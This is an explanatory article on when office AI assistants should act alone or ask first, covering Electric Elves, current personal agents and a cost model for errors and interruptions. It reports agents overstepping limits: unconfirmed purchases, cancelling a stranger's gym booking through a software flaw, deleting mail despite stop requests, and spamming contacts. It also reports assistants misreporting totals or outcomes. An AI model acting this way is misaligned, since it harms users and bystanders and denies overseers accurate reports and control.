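# When an office assistant acts alone and gets it wrong: the costs, who bears them, and when the assistant should ask first

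## What these assistants do and why their small errors matter

An office assistant is software that acts for one user. With access to a calendar and a mailbox, it can send messages, answer invitations, move meetings, order lunch or volunteer the user for a job that somebody has to do. Researchers were building such programs in the 1990s, and since 2025 the large AI companies have offered them to the public, mostly as "personal agents". The user, an employer or the company that sets the defaults has to decide how much the assistant may do before it checks with the user, and that decision is harder than it looks for such small tasks.

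Suggesting an action is different from taking it, even when the same program does both. Google's help page *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* includes a sample instruction for the company's personal agent to notify the user when a flight is late and propose a new itinerary. In a sample from Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark*, the agent copies the details of every new booking confirmation into a spreadsheet. A proposal takes the user time to read but has no effect if ignored, while the agent changes the spreadsheet whether or not the user ever looks at it.

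This hardly matters with a spreadsheet, but much of what an office assistant handles involves other people. If the assistant cancels a meeting, it disappears from every attendee's calendar, and one of them may already be driving there. If the assistant cancelled it without asking, and the user would have refused or wanted it done differently, the assistant has committed an erroneous autonomous action.

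Most of these errors are small, such as half an hour lost or an unwanted sandwich. They matter because the assistant faces the same few decisions all day, and because the people who lose time are often not the ones who chose to use it. People also hand over these chores to save time, and one mistake that takes twenty minutes to fix cancels the time saved by doing many chores correctly.

### Electric Elves

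The best documented assistant of this kind is Electric Elves, a team of programs that took over part of the office work of a research group at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute on 1 June 2000. In *Electric Elves*, Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues count about 15 programs, including nine proxies, each acting for one person. The others included a flight tracker, a scheduler and two matchmakers, which looked up who could do a given task or who shared a research interest. The system ran day and night, with breaks for repairs and improvements, and the published message counts cover the seven months to the end of December. The group was still using it the following April, with funding from the American defence research agency DARPA, according to *The Hardest Working Elves in Cyberspace* (2001), a news item from USC Viterbi, the university's engineering school.

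The users of Electric Elves were largely the people who had built it. Unlike the customers of a consumer product, they understood the software and worked together every day, and any lesson from the system has to allow for that difference.

The researchers called each person's proxy Friday, after the servant in *Robinson Crusoe*. Friday could reach its user through the workstation screen, a voice channel, a mobile phone or a Palm VII, a handheld computer with a wireless link. Its information about the user's whereabouts came from the calendar, activity at the user's computer, infrared signals inside the building and, outside it, a GPS receiver attached to the Palm. None of these sources showed what the user wanted. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) write in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* that Friday faced considerable uncertainty about its user's intentions and even about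 the user's location.

The most common job was managing meetings. Suppose a user has a meeting at ten on his calendar, but at a quarter to ten his GPS receiver shows him on the other side of town. Friday asks him whether to cancel the meeting, delay it, or let the others go ahead without him. If he answers, Friday sends his decision to the other attendees' Fridays, which tell their users. If he doesn't answer, Friday has to choose one of the three options itself.

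Before Electric Elves, one member of the group recruited speakers for its research meetings by email. Electric Elves held an auction instead. Each user's Friday agent could submit a bid stating whether the user was capable of giving the talk and whether the user was willing. A matchmaker determined capability, while Friday had to ask the user about willingness or estimate it. An auctioneer program then compared the bids and assigned the slot, unless the human team leader stepped in. The auctioneer also had to decide how long to wait for more bids, since each day of waiting left the speaker less time to prepare.

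For lunch, Friday picked from nearby restaurants, favoured meals that other people had rated highly, and faxed the order with delivery instructions. The owner of a local Subway remarked that "more and more computers are getting to order food", but Friday had less freedom than this suggests. Chalupsky and colleagues count meal orders among the decisions that the system still handled without any autonomy, and a screen reproduced by Scerri and colleagues shows Friday asking the user whether to order at all. Friday also posted its user's location on a web page, so colleagues did not have to look for one another.

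A mistake about whether one person will be on time for a meeting affects everyone invited, because a meeting needs them all at once. If one attendee comes late or stays away, the rest waste their time, and moving the meeting disrupts everybody's schedule, including the schedules of those already in the room. Scerri and colleagues report that, over several months, the Fridays made many thousands of decisions about whether to act alone. Even a low error rate would have been noticeable in a group of nine.

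### The user knows best and has other things to do

USC Viterbi describes a case where the system worked as its builders hoped. Milind Tambe, who led the group, was stuck in traffic on the way back from collecting a visitor at the airport. GPS data showed that he would miss the start of a meeting. His Friday signalled the others, and the meeting moved to a later time without Tambe doing anything.

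A phone call from the car would have achieved the same thing. It would also have established whether Tambe wanted the meeting to wait for him, which the GPS data could not. He might have preferred his colleagues to start without him, or planned to join by phone. Users nearly always know better than the assistant what they want, so if only the quality of the decision mattered, the assistant should ask every time.

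An assistant cannot ask about everything, because questions take up the user's time as well. If each chore becomes a message to read and answer, the user might as well do the chore. When a journalist tried out Operator, an early shopping agent from OpenAI, for AARP's *Are You Ready to Let an AI Agent Shop for You?* in 2025, it asked him whether it could substitute another brand of plant-based hot dog. Some shoppers would want to be asked and others would take whatever was on the shelf, but an assistant with only a shopping list cannot tell which the user would prefer.

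Chalupsky and colleagues describe the opposing risk. The more decisions Friday made alone, the more time and effort it saved, but it had so little information about its user's state and preferences that it could order an expensive dinner for someone who was not hungry, or volunteer a busy person for a talk. Asking is also difficult because the user may not answer. Scerri and colleagues point out that after sending an email, the assistant may not be able to tell whether the user has read it, and meanwhile other people may be waiting for the decision.

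The researchers chose an arrangement called adjustable autonomy, in which the assistant decides case by case whether to act alone or hand the decision to a person. For example, it might accept a coffee with a close colleague by itself but ask before accepting an invitation to speak abroad. Handing over the decision is called a transfer of control. If the assistant finds that a three o'clock meeting clashes with a dental appointment and messages the user to ask which should move, control passes to the user. If the user doesn't reply and the assistant eventually moves one of the appointments by itself, control has passed back.

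So autonomy in this sense can change within a single morning, and it is separate from how good the assistant is at its work. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, defines autonomy as the degree to which an agent acts independently of its user's involvement, and capability as how well it performs on tests. A user can have an excellent scheduler ask about every appointment, or let a poor one change the calendar freely. A better model therefore does not by itself settle how much the assistant should do alone, although it does affect how likely errors are. Friday made some serious errors under its first rules for when to act and when to ask, and a later version avoided them.

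### What assistants do in 2026, and when they ask

Current assistants do the same chores, mostly without the sensors. Muse, which Meta released in the United States in September 2026, takes instructions by message in its own app or in WhatsApp. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it can send email, book travel, fill in forms and negotiate a price, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. It can also make suggestions unprompted. Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop* adds that Muse connects to Google's office software and the restaurant booking service OpenTable, and that it can draw up a grocery list, compare prices and place the order. Global News' *Meta’s AI agent Muse is stirring growing privacy fears. What to know* (2026) gives the example of a dinner party, for which Muse can send the invitations, keep track of guests' dietary restrictions and order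 the food.

By default, Muse asks before it sends an email or makes a purchase. *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (Axios, 2026) explains that Muse proposes each action and a separate program called Sentinel allows it, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval. Lower-risk tasks that the user has authorised before go through without a new request. Users can let the agent read a service without changing anything there, and they can limit a permission to one task, one transaction or a period of time. Meta's executives told Axios that Muse doesn't ask more often because people who have to approve every small step start approving by reflex, and then the approval protects nobody. That is a fair argument for fewer questions, but it doesn't settle which actions count as small.

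Google's Gemini Spark has a longer published list of things it can do in an office. It can answer calendar invitations, create events, change their time or place, and cancel them. In Gmail it can draft, forward and reply to emails. It can shop, book travel and reserve a table through the Chrome browser, and GB News' *Gemini Spark is a 'proactive' AI agent to manage your Gmail* mentions a link to the grocery service Instacart. Users can also give it standing instructions that run at a set time or when something happens, such as an email arriving.

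Google says it designed Spark to ask for confirmation before certain actions, including sending communications, modifying the user's data, making purchases and submitting web forms. Spark also asks before each task that involves browsing the web. The technology news site Android Authority describes Spark preparing a booking and then leaving the final confirmation to the user.

"Designed to ask" does not mean that Spark will always ask. GB News reported the phrase as an assurance that Spark would never spend money or send email without checking. But an onboarding screen that Android Authority saw before the launch warned that the agent might in some situations make purchases or share sensitive information without asking. A leaked screen is weak evidence about the finished product, but Google still calls Spark experimental, says its safeguards do not guarantee protection against all risks,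 and warns that a user who is offline when a standing instruction runs may be unable to stop an unintended action. Anyone deciding what to delegate should expect Spark to ask for confirmation usually, but not always.

Newer products lean further towards office work. OpenAI announced Dots in late September 2026. HotNews.ro's *Noua promisiune a industriei AI riscă să aducă și mai mult haos*, a Romanian overview of the field, describes them as agents that carry a project through while the user does something else, for instance by researching a market and keeping a report up to date. Anthropic's Claude Duet, presented on 21 October, can check a user's work applications, prepare a morning summary of what needs an answer and find a free slot for a meeting. In most of these examples, the assistant reads or prepares material, so an error stays on the user's own screen until the user acts on it.

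Assistants' default rules for when to ask for approval have varied. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. It graded autonomy by the user's role, from operator, who directs the work, through collaborator, consultant and approver, to observer, who only watches. ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's successor to Operator, stopped for approval at sensitive steps such as the checkout. Perplexity's Comet, an agent built into a web browser, worked on its own once the user had started it. HubSpot's Breeze, which companies use to build agents for their own workflows, required approval by default, but agents triggered by a change to a record could run in the background without it. An employee may therefore work with an assistant that follows approval rules a colleague chose months ago.

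Consumer assistants now follow much the same rule, which is to ask before spending money or sending email. Electric Elves dealt mostly with decisions that involve neither. Meta's launch statement lists email and purchases as sensitive but does not mention moving a meeting. Google's phrase about modifying the user's data seems to cover cancelling a meeting. However, Google explicitly requires users to review planned edits to shared documents and states no such requirement for the calendar, even though a calendar entry with six attendees is effectively shared too.

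## The kinds of error and how each comes about

Buying things and sending email are only part of what can go wrong. Sorted by their effect, the errors of an office assistant fall into six kinds:

- committing the user's time, for instance by accepting an invitation or volunteering the user for a job
- cancelling or moving something, such as a meeting or a flight
- spending money that the user had not agreed to spend
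- ordering the wrong thing, or the wrong amount of the right thing
- repeating a small nuisance until it is no longer small
- speaking for the user in a message that he or she would not have sent

The kinds of error overlap. An unwanted restaurant booking takes up an evening and may also cost a fee. Errors with the same effect can also need different fixes. In Electric Elves, two users' assistants each wrongly cancelled a meeting. One had learned a bad rule and the other had run out of time waiting for an answer, so correcting the rule would not have prevented the second cancellation.

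### How Friday learned when to ask

In Electric Elves, each user's Friday first learned its rules from that user's answers. Scerri and colleagues borrowed the method from CAP, an earlier program that had scheduled meetings successfully. Whenever a decision came up, Friday recorded a dozen attributes of the situation, chosen by the researchers, and asked the user what to do. It also asked whether it should make such decisions by itself in future.

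The answers went into C4.5, an algorithm that Ross Quinlan published in 1993. C4.5 turns past cases into a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer leads either to another question or to a result. It splits the cases on the attribute that best separates them by outcome, then repeats this within each group. A tree for meetings might begin with whether the user is in the building, go on to how many people are coming, and end at "delay the meeting".

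Friday used two of these trees, one to choose the action and the other to determine whether to carry it out alone or leave the decision to the user.

Early tests went well, but the researchers soon found that when the second tree favoured asking, Friday asked and then waited indefinitely for an answer. The other attendees would arrive at the meeting room and wait for news from the missing person's Friday, which was still waiting for its user. The researchers therefore added a five-minute time-out, after which Friday acted by itself.

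This helped but undermined the second tree. The time-out applied only to decisions that Friday had learned to leave to the user, and after five minutes without a reply, Friday made those decisions itself.

### The four failures

The group then ran this version around the clock, and Scerri and colleagues describe four "dramatic failures" that followed.

In one case, the Friday assistant belonging to Tambe, the group's leader, cancelled his meeting with the division director. The researchers attributed this to over-generalisation, meaning that Friday had extended a pattern in its training examples to a case where the pattern did not hold. As an invented example, suppose Tambe had told Friday to cancel three meetings he could not reach in time, all with students who could easily come back the next day. A decision tree built from those three cases need not check who the other person is, because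 that never made a difference, and without that check it would treat the director like a student.

Scerri and colleagues accept that C4.5 might in theory have learned to handle all the special cases with a very large amount of training data, but one user answering questions about his own meetings does not produce that much. Meetings with a division director are also likely to be rare, so its decision tree would have the fewest examples of the cases where a mistake is most embarrassing.

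Another Friday assistant, acting for David Pynadath, cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. This time the researchers blamed the time-out, which forced Friday to choose when it couldn't choose well. Friday was right to leave the decision to Pynadath, but wrong to cancel when he didn't answer. It could have delayed the meeting a little, which would have given him more time to answer and done much less harm than cancelling.

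Over-generalisation and the time-out together led Tambe's Friday to volunteer him for a presentation he did not want to give. Friday had drawn too broad a rule from a few examples and acted on it when the time-out came. Only Tambe knew whether he was willing to speak, but Friday answered for him, which committed his time and misreported his wishes to his colleagues.

The remaining failure had a different cause. A Friday delayed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, for a total of about four hours. According to Scerri and colleagues, it was applying a learned rule correctly. A five-minute delay is reasonable when someone is running late, and the user might well have approved it. But Friday treated each decision as if it were the first, and its rule didn't account for the nuisance to the other people in the meeting, who had to keep changing their plans. A single longer delay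 would have troubled them less. Each decision looked fine on its own, so the error could only be found by reviewing the whole series.

### Misreading the situation

A good rule still produces a bad action if the assistant has the facts wrong. Friday relied partly on computer activity to locate its user, so it counted someone reading at his desk as absent. It could then delay a meeting he was about to walk into. Another sensor or a quick question might fix that, but better training would not.

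Current assistants mostly read web pages rather than sensors, and they misread web pages too. In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), the reporter Geoffrey Fowler describes a week with OpenAI's Operator, which worked through its own web browser. He asked it to look for a cheaper internet plan, and it reported one for $13 a month. The plan cost $13 less than the $68 he was paying, but Operator had missed the minus sign. It also got a date wrong on a calendar.

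A misread unit could explain a popular but unverified Reddit story about an agent that bought too much garlic. The poster had let OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own devices, do the weekly grocery shopping. After about three months of good orders, it bought 40 heads of garlic. Winstand retells the story in *My favorite OpenClaw thread this week* and explains that the agent selected two kilograms when the user wanted two heads. In a second post, *I read the r/openclaw garlic thread so you don’t have to*, Winstand calls this only the likely cause and adds that the shop's page defaulted to kilograms. Both posts first appeared on the site of a company that sells AI model access to people who run such agents, and neither adds independent evidence of the order. The mechanism is believable, since a "2" in a quantity box means nothing without its unit, but the reported three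 months of good orders don't establish how reliable such an agent is.

### A question taken as an order

The best documented purchase error of recent years also comes from Fowler's week with Operator. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* dates it to 7 February 2025. Fowler gave Operator his address and asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". Operator needed his logins for grocery delivery services to search, and Fowler did not think at the time about the credit cards saved in those accounts.

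Operator first found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order. Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it moved on to the delivery service Instacart instead, and he left his computer. A few minutes later, his credit card app notified him of a purchase. Operator had ordered a dozen eggs for $13.19. With $7.99 for delivery, $4 in service fees, $3 for priority, a $3 tip and 25 cents for a bag, the bill came to $31.43.

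Operator reported the purchase afterwards, but it gave the total as $19.68. Fowler thinks the checkout screen probably hid some of the fees. If he had relied on Operator's report, he would have believed he had spent nearly $12 less than he had.

OpenAI's rules required Operator to get the user's confirmation before any significant or irreversible action, such as a purchase. The company told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. It was investigating why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", and it promised stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous situations in which the agent should ask. OpenAI identified the step that failed but did not explain why it failed. The word "occasionally" suggests that the company knew of other cases, but it did not tell Fowler how many.

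A confirmation request would have stopped the purchase without improving the choice of eggs. Fowler had asked for the cheapest dozen, and Operator picked one that cost more than twice as much as the first it had found. The first site's minimum order complicates the comparison, but $31.43 is hard to call cheap. An assistant that asks permission can still propose the wrong thing, and a user who trusts it may approve.

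Users of Instinct, an invitation-only assistant, have complained of similar errors. People text or call it to arrange appointments, reservations, shopping and flights, according to NDTV Profit's *What Is Instinct?* (2026). Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026) includes several complaints. One user says he asked for a flight's cancellation terms and Instinct cancelled the flight. Another says he had to pay $200 after Instinct made a restaurant reservation he had not authorised. The article calls this a no-show fee in its headline and a cancellation fee in its text. All of these are unverified claims that users posted on X.

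If the claim about the flight is true, that case resembles the one with the eggs. Shops often add their fees at the checkout, and an airline may show the cost of cancelling only to someone who has started to cancel, so an assistant looking up either figure ends up one click away from buying or cancelling. A person at that point knows he came only to look, but the assistant has to keep track of the purpose of the request through every page and recognise which button would place the order or cancel the flight.

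An Australian case from August 2026 went further because the loss fell on a stranger. NDTV's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Booking System* retells a report by the Australian broadcaster ABC about a man it calls Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI products. While trying out OpenClaw with Anthropic's Claude model, he asked the agent to book a popular morning class at his gym. The agent found a flaw in the booking software that let it reserve places months further ahead than the gym allowed.

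Andrew was also fourth on the waiting list for a class later that week, and he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent replied, in a message quoted by Willison (2026), that the system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It had tested this by cancelling the reservation of the person who was first on the list, "and it actually went through", so Andrew was now third. He asked the agent to reverse the change, and it said it could not. The Australian government's signals agency, ASD (2026), cites ABC's report and describes this as a way of achieving the task that the user had not explicitly approved.

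Neither of Andrew's requests mentioned anyone else's place, and he probably never thought to forbid touching it. A human assistant would have known not to. Users cannot list every method they would forbid, so an assistant that may use any method the software permits will sooner or later find one of them.

### Instructions that cover too much, or get lost

An assistant can also err while following an instruction the user really gave. Koskela (2026), in *How to get Copilot to stop automatically accepting your manager's meetings?*, describes clicking a pop-up in Outlook that offered to let Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, answer invitations for him. Copilot then began accepting his manager's meetings as soon as they arrived, before he could intervene.

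Koskela found the feature harder to turn off than to turn on. He could find no settings page that listed his instructions. When he asked Copilot for help, it directed him to an older, unrelated Outlook feature and refused to tell him which instructions he had given. He concluded that he could change them only by chatting with Copilot and calling them "email triage". Microsoft's name for the feature, "Copilot calendar instructions", triggered a safety filter. This is one blogger's light-hearted account, and he does not know whether anyone else has had the same trouble.

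When Friday was being trained, it asked its user whether it should make such decisions alone in future, and a user who said yes was agreeing to cases he had not yet seen. Koskela gave the same sort of general consent with his click. He may have been happy for Copilot to accept most invitations, but his manager kept using the gaps in his calendar for calls that the manager considered more important, and Koskela wanted to look at those invitations before they were accepted.

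A single command can also affect more than the user intended. In August 2026, a Delta Air Lines customer asked the airline's AI Concierge to cancel her outbound flight from New York to Los Angeles and keep the return. View from the Wing's *Delta’s AI Told A Passenger Her Flight Home Was Safe* (2026) reproduces the assistant's reply, which confirmed that the return flight remained booked. The refund record she posted lists both flights as cancelled, with all 32,400 of her air miles returned. That record makes the error better documented than the complaints about Instinct. The article's author guesses that both flights were on one ticket and that the cancellation applied to the whole ticket. This was the airline's assistant, but a personal assistant could make the same mistake. Calendars carry the same risk, because the command that removes this Tuesday's meeting is very similar to the one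 that removes every Tuesday's.

The assistant also reported what the passenger had asked for as if it had happened. Operator made a similar error when it gave the wrong total for the eggs. A user who checks only the assistant's summary may miss these errors, so it is better to check the airline's record or the credit card statement.

An assistant can also lose an instruction. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, connected the OpenClaw agent to her real mailbox after it had done well on a small test mailbox. The Verge reports that she had told it not to act without checking first, but that it "lost" the instruction and started deleting her mail while she messaged it to stop. TechCrunch's *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* suggests that the agent may have skipped her latest instruction and gone back to those for the test mailbox. TechCrunch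 could not independently verify what happened. If Yue's account is right, an instruction to ask first offers little protection when it exists only in the conversation, because the agent can lose it.

Agents that act too often have caused the same kind of trouble as the 50 delays, and faster. Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, used OpenClaw to send himself a news digest every morning, and later also gave it access to Apple's iMessage service. Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) reports that, by his account, the agent then sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and also wrote to other people in his contacts. Those contacts had reason to think the messages came from Boyd, so the agent was also speaking for the user. Direct Message News mentions an Instinct user whose account with the reservation service Resy was temporarily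 suspended after the assistant repeatedly tried to make bookings.

Telling the agent to stop does not always help. Clawdbytes (2026) summarises a WIRED reporter's experience with OpenClaw. He gave the agent a grocery list, and it kept going back to the checkout with a single serving of guacamole, although he had repeatedly told it not to.

### What case reports cannot show

These cases don't show how common such errors are. Scerri and colleagues chose their four failures to explain why they gave up the first design, and they do not say how many decisions Friday made under it. The many thousands of decisions they report were made by the version that replaced it, so they can't be used to calculate the first design's error rate.

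Press reports are even less suited to counting. A $31 purchase of eggs makes a good story, while a wrong calendar date from the same week got half a sentence. Many errors probably go unreported because the user fixes them in a minute or never notices them. Others would be counted twice in a tally of headlines. The NZ Herald reprinted Fowler's article on the eggs, which is the only source for the AI Incident Database's entry, and The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026) repeats Boyd's story from Bloomberg.

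An error can go unnoticed when a task appears to have gone well. For Afar's *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents*, a travel writer asked Google's Gemini agent to find a flight from Washington to Cancún. After 21 minutes, it found one for $767 and asked for approval before buying. Google's ordinary AI search found a fare $138 lower in less than ten seconds. A traveller who had approved the first flight would have overpaid without knowing, and no incident database would have recorded the error.

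Case reports are also unreliable about what caused an error. The builders of Electric Elves could examine their own software, but most accounts of recent errors come from users who saw only the result, so the explanations are largely guesses. The products also change quickly, so an error from February 2025 may no longer be possible, and new ones may have appeared.

The single well-documented case of Fowler's eggs is still enough to show that a rule requiring confirmation before every purchase did not always work. To find out how often the rule fails, someone would have to record every purchase the assistant considered, including those where it asked for confirmation as required.

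## Putting a price on an error and on a question

A wrong sandwich and a cancelled flight each add one to a count of errors. Anyone deciding how much an assistant may do alone also needs to know what each error costs and what asking first would have cost.

The error cost, C, is everything that everyone loses if the assistant's action turns out to be wrong: money, the user's time, other people's time, the work of repair, and harm to working relations. The cost of asking, k, is the cost of interrupting the user for a decision. The two are easiest to compare in dollars, so the examples below value everyone's time at $60 an hour, or $1 a minute. This rate and the prices and durations in the examples are invented. An employer could use payroll figures instead, but a single rate keeps the assistant from being more careless with junior staff's time.

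### What goes into the cost of an error

Money is the easiest part to measure, because there is usually a receipt. The loss is the amount paid, minus any refund and whatever the purchase is still worth to the user. Fowler paid $31.43 for eggs he had not agreed to buy, but his loss may have been smaller because he received the eggs.

A clock can measure the user's time, including the time it takes to notice an error. A rough estimate of the time other people lose is the number of people affected multiplied by the minutes each loses. For a meeting, the assistant can read the number of people from the invitation and only has to guess the minutes.

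Repair means cancelling the order, apologising or finding a new slot. Most of it is somebody's time, so the sum should not count the same ten minutes twice. Repair is still worth listing separately because the work involved depends so much on when somebody notices the error. A user who withdraws from a talk on the afternoon of the error needs to send one email, whereas withdrawing the day before the talk leaves the organiser without a speaker.

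Harm to working relations can't be measured in hours. A client whose appointment disappears may conclude that the user doesn't value the business, and no record will show it. But users can usually rank such harms, such as whether they would rather have the assistant wrongly cancel coffee with a friend or lunch with a client. It also helps to ask how much of their own time they would give up to prevent the error. If a user would spend an hour to avoid offending the client, avoiding that harm is worth at least $60 to that user. This figure is a guess, but it is better than leaving the harm out, which amounts to pricing it at zero.

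Scerri and colleagues had to make such estimates for Electric Elves when they replaced Friday's first rules with a version that weighed costs explicitly. Instead of dollars, they used relative weights for rescheduling a meeting, keeping the other attendees waiting, contacting the user and the value of the meeting itself. The cost of rescheduling depended on the number of attendees, the length of the delay and how soon the meeting was due to start. They thought it could vary about tenfold, since rescheduling an informal chat between colleagues is much less trouble than rescheduling a full lecture room at five on a Friday afternoon.

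### Four invented examples

The table lists prices for a wrong lunch and for three errors modelled on the failures of Friday's first version. The fifty delays have two rows, one for a single notice and one for the whole series.

| Error | What people lose | Cost (C) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong lunch | A $15 meal | $15 |
| Unwanted presentation | 8 hours of preparation | $480 |
| Ten-person meeting wrongly cancelled | 5 minutes each to rebook, 50 minutes in all | $50 |
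| One notice that a meeting is delayed | Half a minute for each of nine colleagues | $4.50 |
| Fifty such notices | 225 minutes in all | $225 |

The $15 for lunch is the price of the wasted meal. It excludes any trip to buy another, because the user would also have had to go out if the assistant had ordered nothing. But it also omits the medical harm if the user is allergic to peanuts and the meal contains them. Averaging a rare medical emergency into the cost of lunch would not help much. A hard limit, meaning a rule that the assistant may never break, suits that case better.

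The $480 estimate for the presentation assumes that the user gives the talk. A user who backs out at once might lose ten minutes and take up twenty of the organiser's, for a total cost of $30. But the user may find out late, or may feel that backing out would look worse than giving the talk. The estimate could also be too high because some of the eight hours might produce slides the user needs anyway.

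The $50 for the cancelled meeting covers only the rebooking, not what the meeting was supposed to achieve. Friday's later version included that value. It assigned a meeting some value if it took place, more if Friday's own user attended, and none if it did not happen. If ten people need a decision before they can continue their work, a week's delay will cost far more than the time they spend checking their calendars. A single attendee who has already travelled for an hour adds $60, more than the entire rebooking.

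By the same method, Tambe's cancelled meeting with the division director cost $10 if only the two of them were due to attend and each needed five minutes to rebook. Cancelling a ten-person research meeting would cost $50, five times as much. Most employees would probably rather rebook with nine colleagues than explain to a director why a program had cancelled their appointment, so the measurable costs put the two errors in the wrong order. The offence to the director would have to be valued at more than $40 to reverse that order, and a user who would give up an hour to avoid the conversation values avoiding it at $60 or more.

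The $225 for fifty delay notices is probably too low, because multiplying $4.50 by fifty gives the last notice the same cost as the first. Scerri and colleagues thought that a third delay to the same meeting cost much more than the first, since each delay annoyed the other attendees more. In the later version of Friday, the cost depended on how many times the meeting had already moved, and it was infinite from the fourth rescheduling on, which amounted to a ban. Even if the cost per notice stayed the same, an assistant that priced each notice separately would never consider a cost above $4.50.

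Prices this rough may still be good enough. Scerri and colleagues tested how much the exact weights mattered by changing one at a time. For each setting, they counted how often Friday would ask, delay the meeting or announce whether its user was coming, across the 2,800 meeting situations the program distinguished. Small changes to the weights they had used for rescheduling and for colleagues' waiting time made little difference. Friday's behaviour was much more sensitive to the value of holding the meeting without the user, although small changes around the value they had chosen did not matter.

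They warn that an assistant in another setting could fall in a range where small changes in price do affect the decision. Halving and doubling each price is a simple way to check. If the assistant should ask before accepting a presentation both when an error costs $240 and when it costs $960, there is no need to settle whether the preparation takes eight hours or nine.

### What a question costs

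The simplest estimate of k is the cost of the time a user needs to read and answer a question. If that takes a minute, k is $1, so one unwanted presentation costs as much as 480 questions and one wrong lunch costs as much as 15.

But a question can also interrupt the user's other work, which then takes time to resume. Friday's weights allowed for some of this by penalizing contact through a mobile phone more than a dialog box on the workstation, where the user was already looking at the screen.

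*Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks* (Iqbal and Horvitz, 2007) measured such interruptions in ordinary office work. The researchers installed logging software on the computers of 27 people at Microsoft, including managers, researchers and software developers, and collected 2,267 hours of activity over two weeks. The software recorded each email and instant messaging alert, and which windows people used before and after it. If someone switched to the program that sent an alert within 15 seconds of receiving it, the researchers assumed the alert was the reason.

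By that measure, 41% of email alerts and 71% of instant messaging alerts caused an immediate switch. People who went to their email took an average of nine and a half minutes to return to any of the programs they had left. After an immediate switch, they took another sixteen and a half minutes on average to get back to where they had been in their work. For instant messages, the averages were eight and eleven minutes.

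Adding up the two email figures gives 26 minutes, which would make k $26 instead of $1, but that is too high because not all of that time was lost. People spent part of it answering the message, reading other mail and doing other jobs, some of which they would have had to do later anyway. Also, only 41% of email alerts caused an immediate switch. If the 26 minutes apply only to those, the average over all alerts is about 11 minutes, or $11. Some very long absences also raised the averages, so a typical interruption was probably shorter.

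Iqbal and Horvitz inferred that people who waited before responding to an email alert had chosen their own moment to switch. These people still needed almost as long to get back into their work, just under 16 minutes, so much of the recovery time seems to come with any change of task. The people interviewed afterwards all said that they habitually checked their email without an alert. A question from the assistant that arrives during such a check may take up little more than the minute needed to answer it.

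In slides from a 2008 talk, Gloria Mark, who studies office work at the University of California, Irvine, reports that the people she observed resumed 82% of their interrupted work on the same day, after an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds (Mark, 2008). In between, they worked on about two other projects. These observations are the source of the often-quoted claim that people need 23 minutes to recover from an interruption, but the figure measures how long the original task lay untouched, not how long people took to concentrate again. They did report that getting back into the work was hard.

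An assistant can't be blamed for all the task switching in an office. Mark, Gonzalez and Harris (2005), in *No Task Left Behind?*, observed 24 information workers in detail and found that fragmented work was normal. In an interview published by Gallup, Mark said that people are as likely to interrupt themselves as to be interrupted by others.

*The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008) describes a laboratory experiment that gives a better idea of what the interruption itself does. Forty-eight people, mostly German university students, played a human resources manager who had returned from holiday to a full inbox. They answered three batches of 12 emails. During one batch, nobody disturbed them. During the other two, a "supervisor" contacted them about every two minutes by telephone or instant message. The supervisor's questions were about human resources in one of these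 batches and about unrelated matters in the other, such as "How many hot dogs do we need for 240 employees?"

After subtracting the time spent on the interruptions, the researchers found that people worked faster when interrupted. The undisturbed batch took 22.8 minutes on average, compared with 20.3 minutes when the questions related to the work and 20.6 when they did not. The interrupted emails were slightly shorter, but they were just as polite and contained no more errors.

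Participants worked faster when they were interrupted, but they also found the work more stressful. On a 20-point scale, they rated their stress at 6.9 without interruptions and at more than 9 with them. Their frustration rose from 4.7 to about 6.5, and they also reported more effort and time pressure. Mark and her colleagues suggest that people who expect interruptions work faster to make up for the time they will lose. Because the researchers measured only the total time, they could not rule out that people were slower immediately after each question and caught up later.

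An assistant's question may therefore take little of the user's working time and still be unpleasant. Like harm to working relations, this strain is easier to rank than to price. People took about as long over their emails whether or not the questions related to what they were doing, and they found both kinds about as stressful, so the experiment doesn't support the idea that related questions are only a small burden. But the supervisor interrupted every two minutes, far more often than users would tolerate from an assistant, and each batch lasted only about 20 minutes, so the results don't show how people would feel about five questions a day for a year.

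These measurements are also nearly two decades old, from a time when few offices used group chat or smartphones. More recent work has looked at remedies. *TimeToFocus* (Borghouts, Brumby and Cox, 2020) reports that people take shorter interruptions when they get feedback on how long their interruptions last, but it does not provide a new measurement of how much an alert disrupts work.

It therefore seems reasonable to start with k = $1 for a user who is between tasks or already reading messages, and perhaps $10 for one who is concentrating. The $10 figure is a judgement based on the Microsoft data, and a particular user's own records would be a better basis. If several questions can wait, sending them together saves most of the cost, because the user has to stop work only once.

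The same correction applies to everyone else the assistant contacts. The $225 price of the fifty delay notices is based on each colleague losing half a minute per notice. If each notice also broke their concentration, so that they lost two minutes instead, the price would be $900.

### What it costs to do nothing

An assistant that never acts takes no wrong actions, but it leaves the chores to the user. Cranshaw, Elwany and colleagues (2017) built Calendar.help, a service that let people delegate their scheduling by email, because busy people spend significant time arranging meetings. Suppose setting up one meeting takes a user ten minutes, and that time is worth $10. The user then loses $10 each time the assistant doesn't arrange a meeting that it would have arranged correctly.

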